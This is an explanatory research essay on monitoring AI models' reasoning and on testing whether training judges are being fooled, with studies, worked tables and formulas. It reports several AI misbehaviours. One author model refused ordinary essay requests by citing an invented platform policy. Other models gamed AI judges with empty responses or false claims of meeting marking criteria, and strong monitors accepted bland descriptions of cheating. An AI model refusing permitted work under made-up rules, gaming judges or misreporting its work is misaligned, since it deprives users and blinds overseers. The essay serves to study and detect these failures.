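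That explains some models better than others. OpenAI's older o3 model produced strings like "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", which don't resemble anyone's notes. Repeating a word doesn't save space either, so this text might be a useless pattern that training never removed. Words can also gradually take on meanings specific to the model while the grammar stays English, which would be harder for a monitor to notice than gibberish.

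Comparing companies can't settle the matter, because a company whose models reason in clear English may have trained them to. Experiments on a single model would tell us more:

- Reword the strange passages in plain English and let the model continue. If it succeeds less often, the exact wording was doing some of the work.
- Measure the importance of strange steps with the method Du and colleagues used. If the chance of reaching the answer hardly moves at any of them, and deleting them all does no harm either, they are probably filler.
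- Give people an hour's practice with the notation and some solved examples. If they can then predict the model's next step, the difficulty was largely the reader's.
- Train a model from a clear starting point with no reward on its reasoning, and see whether its vocabulary drifts as it improves.

The choice of monitor depends on why the reasoning is hard to read. If it is written in human shorthand, the reader needs some practice. Filler is mostly a nuisance. If the wording carries meaning that practice doesn't reveal, a human is the wrong reader, and any model used to translate the text needs checking too.

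### What each monitor misses

What a monitor sees matters as much as which monitor is used. OpenAI compared monitors that saw only Astra's reasoning, only its actions, or both. Actions are enough to reveal many severe harms, such as deleting important data, but they are much less useful for detecting deliberately poor work, which can look the same as an honest mistake. A monitor that sees only the reasoning misses whatever the model leaves out, and it can also raise false alarms because it can't see that a user later approved an action. OpenAI's monitoring uses both reasoning and actions.

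A weak model is cheap enough to read all of the reasoning, but it misses errors it lacks the knowledge to recognise. How easily it could continue an author's text predicted its accuracy as a monitor in mathematics, but was a poor guide outside mathematics. It may also fail on compressed or unusual wording, though its failures are a useful warning that the reasoning may have become harder to follow.

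A strong model understands more and may be able to read shorthand that people can't. But OpenAI's monitor for Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a strong model and still made mistakes. It accepted some of Astra's bland descriptions of cheating at face value. In long reasoning, it sometimes lost track of whether the user had given approval before or after the model acted. It also raised false alarms over hacks that the monitored model had tried and then undone. In one set of health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave a medical argument that seemed independent of that opinion, so the monitor had little evidence of the influence to find. A strong monitor from the same developer as the model it monitors may also share that model's errors.

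People can judge whether conduct is acceptable when no written rule covers it, and if they can't follow a text, that shows directly that it is no longer readable for people. Their main weakness is how little they can read. Baker and colleagues say that manual monitoring is unlikely to scale as models act in more complex ways and are used more widely. If one transcript in 10,000 contains serious misconduct, someone who reads 1,000 at random has about a 10% chance of seeing a case.

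It therefore makes sense to have a cheap model read everything and a stronger one read what the cheap model flags, along with a random sample of what it clears. People can then decide the doubtful cases. They should also read some ordinary transcripts, without a model's summary or translation, and report where they can't follow the reasoning. Reading a thousand transcripts is enough to notice that the reasoning is becoming unreadable, though too few to find rare misconduct.

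## Testing whether the chosen audience is being fooled

Explanations can become misleading while staying perfectly readable. To find out whether this has happened, a developer needs explanations already known to be right or wrong. The test has four steps:

1. Before training starts, set aside problems with ground truth and never train on them.
2. At regular checkpoints, have the author explain those problems. Record the share of incorrect explanations that the audience accepts, as well as the reward.
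3. Train a separate author only to fool the audience, and record how much optimisation it needs.
4. Show the same explanations to a second audience that played no part in training.

### Choosing the test problems

Testing a model on new problems doesn't help much in finding out whether it is fooling its audience if the same audience grades the answers. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), a model's reward from an AI judge rose on new problems as well as on its training problems. So the model hadn't just memorised the training set, but a trick that fools a judge on one problem may well work on the next. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't yet compared the judge with people or with another judge.

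The ground truth also has to match what the audience judges. Known answers are enough to test an audience that judges answers, but testing one that judges reasoning requires problems with labelled steps, because a correct answer can come with invalid reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully and Iyer, 2026) found this on school mathematics problems where a program could check each step.

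The set should include problems that the author usually fails. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) describes training a small model against AI judges. The model learned to exploit the judge in 7 of 12 runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 matching runs on easy ones. The training algorithm compares each text's reward with the rewards for other attempts at the same problem. When honest attempts mostly fail, a trick that the judge accepts gets a higher reward than most other attempts, so training reinforces it more strongly.

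### Four checkpoints

Approval is a poor substitute for the false acceptance rate. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a user study in which people became worse at spotting wrong answers as the explanations became more convincing.

Suppose a developer has set aside 1,000 problems, and the training audience accepts 95% of correct explanations throughout training. A second audience judges 250 correct and 250 incorrect explanations from each checkpoint, so its score doesn't change just because the AI solves more problems.

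| Checkpoint | Correct explanations | Accepted by training audience | False acceptance rate | Correct share of accepted | Second audience's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 61.0% | 10% | 93.4% | 88% |
| 2 | 700 | 70.1% | 12% | 94.9% | 86% |
| 3 | 720 | 78.2% | 35% | 87.5% | 79% |
| 4 | 700 | 87.5% | 70% | 76.0% | 66% |

The developer should stop at checkpoint 2. The reward doesn't show this, since acceptance rises by eight or nine points every time. The second audience's first drop of two points could be chance, but the next drop of seven points is about three standard errors. Between checkpoints 2 and 3, the author solves 20 more problems, and the training audience accepts 62 more wrong explanations. Someone who wants only the answers and never relies on the audience's verdict might still prefer checkpoint 3. To train further, the developer would have to change the audience,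 for example by retraining it on the errors it accepted, and then test it on fresh problems.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in a real run, which trained a model with half a billion parameters on school mathematics against a judge three times its size. The judge's score climbed while the model's true accuracy peaked early and then collapsed, even though the judge was given the correct answers. The gradient norm, which measures how strongly the reward pulls on the model's weights, rose at the same time. A developer can track the gradient norm without any ground truth. Penalising large gradients prevented the collapse in that run.

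### What a clean result rules out

Suppose the audience accepts none of 300 incorrect explanations. If its false acceptance rate were 1%, the chance of that result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The developer can then be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 incorrect explanations, all rejected. The explanations should come from different problems, because testing ten versions of one mistake adds little to testing one.

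Even if the audience accepts only 1% of wrong explanations, an author can write 100 independent wrong explanations of a problem and submit the best. The chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Training selects in this way over many thousands of texts.

The limit also applies only to texts like the ones in the sample. Lyu and colleagues listed 14 kinds of empty response that fool AI judges, such as a lone opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". One of their judges accepted the lone bracket as a correct answer on 63% of problems. But their untrained author produced such empty responses only 19 times in 174,760 attempts. At that rate, a sample of 300 has about a 3% chance of containing one, so a developer could get a clean result from that judge without discovering the loophole.

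### Training an author to attack

The attacker should be a separate model, like the ones Kirchner and colleagues trained. In the game itself, their sneaky author shared its weights with the helpful one, so the extra time it needed each round might have come from training one network for two roles. The attack should also last at least as long as the real training. An attacker's failure over 2,000 steps is weak evidence about an author that will train for 10,000.

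A cheaper test estimates which known trick the author will find first. Lyu and colleagues call their measure *exposure*:

exposure = responses per training step × how often the author writes the trick × how often the judge accepts it.

With 256 responses per step, a trick that the author writes once in 1,000 responses and the judge accepts 90% of the time is rewarded about 0.2 times per step. A trick that the author writes once in 100 responses and the judge accepts 60% of the time is rewarded about 1.5 times per step. The author should therefore learn the second trick first, even though the judge rejects it more often.

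The author learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the main runs. Exposure correctly predicted the first trick in all 12, while the false acceptance rate alone predicted it in six. The researchers had planted the tricks in the author's earlier training, because it wrote them too rarely on its own for it to learn to exploit the judge within 300 steps. Exposure also can't predict a trick that isn't on the list.

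A judge's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will resist exploitation. In the same study, a judge with 97.9% accuracy on the author's ordinary answers was exploitable in all three runs on hard problems, while a judge with 93.3% accuracy was exploitable in only one of three.

### The general curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller "proxy" models to predict its preferences. As they optimised an author model against a proxy, the gold score, which represented true quality, rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising.

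They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which is how far the author's output probabilities have moved from where they started. With *d* for its square root, two formulas fit the gold score well:

- Picking the best of *n* texts: R(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: R(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α reflects the early gain and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. In the first formula, quality peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that value, *d* = α/β. The researchers fitted this formula on choices among up to 1,000 texts, and it still held at 60,000.

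Proxies that were larger or had more training data led to better gold scores. An author five times larger did not exploit the proxy noticeably more. But KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the amount of optimisation across methods, because reinforcement learning produces a much larger divergence than picking the best text does. Developers who use it to record how much optimisation an attack took should therefore also record the method and the number of steps.

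*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later reports the same curve for methods that train the author directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It reports that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too.

Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for how the amount of preference data changes the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

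√min(log M, K).

Past K ≈ log M, where M is the number of comparisons, further optimisation brings no more gain and risks exploiting the proxy. Collecting more ratings from the same audience raises this limit only slowly. Ten times as many comparisons add only about 2.3 to the safe value of K. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by about 41%. This experiment, like Gao's, used a model as the gold standard, so neither shows at what point further optimisation would start to lower ratings from people.

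### When the second audience is fooled too

The audience that is supposed to detect the fall in quality can miss it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained judges to imitate a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained other models to write texts that those judges would score highly. When the judges scored texts without reasoning first, the writing models approached full marks from the training judge while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell, as in Gao's curve. Using a larger judge delayed this but didn't prevent it.

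When the judges reasoned first, the scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, and after 700 to 1,000 steps they rose much faster. The researchers then read the outputs of one author model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it was refusing to do the work, even though both scores indicated that training had succeeded. Asked for 350 words on habits that lead to success, it replied that platform policy forbade essays. It then wrote a line marking the end of its response, praised its own refusal and quoted an invented policy that banned this specific request. It used this strategy consistently in the more than 100 outputs they inspected. It also scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, where Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%.

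The second audience was too close to the first, because the reasoning judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without that reasoning, gpt-oss-120b did detect the decline. GPT-4.1 played no part in training the judges, but it is also an OpenAI model.

A model therefore doesn't qualify as a second audience just because it is stronger. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) trains authors with either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B as judge and uses GPT-OSS-120B only for evaluation. The evaluation is more independent when Qwen is the judge. In either case, a person should read a few dozen of the highest-scoring texts, which would have exposed the refusals in minutes.

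### Whether a stand-in predicts the intended audience

An audience that no attack fools can still be a poor substitute for the people who will use the explanations. In the prover-verifier game, solutions that were easy for small verifiers to check were also easy for people in a hurry to check, but other comparisons are less encouraging.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared four kinds of reasoning about when events happened: raw reasoning from the model DeepSeek R1, summaries of it, explanations written afterwards, and short, correct traces generated by a program. They trained four small models on each kind and had 100 people rate the reasoning, 25 per kind.

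Training on raw R1 reasoning produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases, but people liked that reasoning least. They rated how well they could follow each step at 3.46 out of 5, compared with 4.54 for the summaries and 4.84 for the program's traces. They also found it the most mentally demanding, rating it 4.65 compared with 2.31 for the program's traces. Those traces, which people found clearest, were among the worst for training.

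However, the models had to learn from the text, while the people only said how well they could follow it, so some of the mismatch may come from the difference in tasks. Separating the effect of the task from the effect of the reader would require giving both the same test.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) comes closer to this. A person and a model each labelled the same 100 pieces of reasoning about a source's claim by how the reasoning treated that claim.

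| Label | Person applied it | Model applied it | Both applied it | Agreement beyond chance (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses the source | 87 | 92 | 87 | 0.74 |
| Questions the source | 24 | 21 | 13 | 0.46 |
| Defers to the source | 54 | 79 | 52 | 0.39 |

The person and the model agreed on plain endorsement but often disagreed about doubt and deference. The person detected mild scepticism in 11 texts where the model detected none. Because only one person judged the texts, some of the disagreement may be individual taste, but a monitor needs to catch this kind of nuance.

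Models' ratings of general readability match human ratings moderately well. *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) found correlations between 0.43 and 0.73 in strength across five datasets, better on average than traditional formulas based on word and sentence length. But in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026), six models rated the abstracts of a major AI conference as about equally readable from 1987 to 2022 and sharply more readable after that, when AI writing assistants became common. The traditional formulas show a steady decline in readability. The paper had no human ratings to compare with, but it attributes the models' higher ratings to the surface fluency of AI-assisted prose. If this is right, it is risky to use a model in place of human readers to judge an AI's explanations.

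When a model stands in for expert readers, its ability matters. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), Korean lawyers and ten models checked whether legal reasoning covered the right issues and resolved them correctly. Strong models agreed with the lawyers to a significant extent, while weaker ones agreed much less.

Weak models and people differ most clearly in how they respond to long reasoning. In the continuation tests of Roytburg and colleagues, weak models got further with long reasoning, even when it repeated itself and often changed direction. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people looking for errors in a model's reasoning complained that it was too long and repetitive, and they lost track of how premises led to conclusions when the model corrected itself.

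A successful comparison may not carry over to the next training run either. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) found that runs with the same starting model and data developed different language habits. They also proved that limiting this drift limits the reward a model can reach. But their measure counts any departure from human text as drift, even giving fewer wrong answers than people do, so the proof doesn't show that keeping reasoning readable must reduce accuracy.

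### Warning signs in the text

Some exploits are visible to anyone who reads the explanations:

- Claims of success. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model increasingly stated that its answer met the marking criteria when the derivation was missing, and the judge could still give it high marks. The remedy was to make the judge quote the passage that earned each mark.
- Comments addressed to the reader, such as a false end to the response or an assessment in the judge's voice, as in the Google DeepMind debate experiment.
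- Appeals to authority, including invented policies and citations.
- Changes to the task. Some of Liu's authors added requirements that their own answers met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's.
- Growing length. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, solutions grew until they hit the length limit, and accuracy dropped abruptly. Correcting for length doesn't cure the wider problem, since the 2024 study of direct training found that over-optimisation continued with a length correction in place.

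These signs reveal crude exploits, but the later sneaky solutions in the prover-verifier game showed none of them, because a single mistranslated sentence was enough to make the answer wrong. Developers should also keep these signs out of the reward, for the same reason they shouldn't penalise a model when a monitor flags it.
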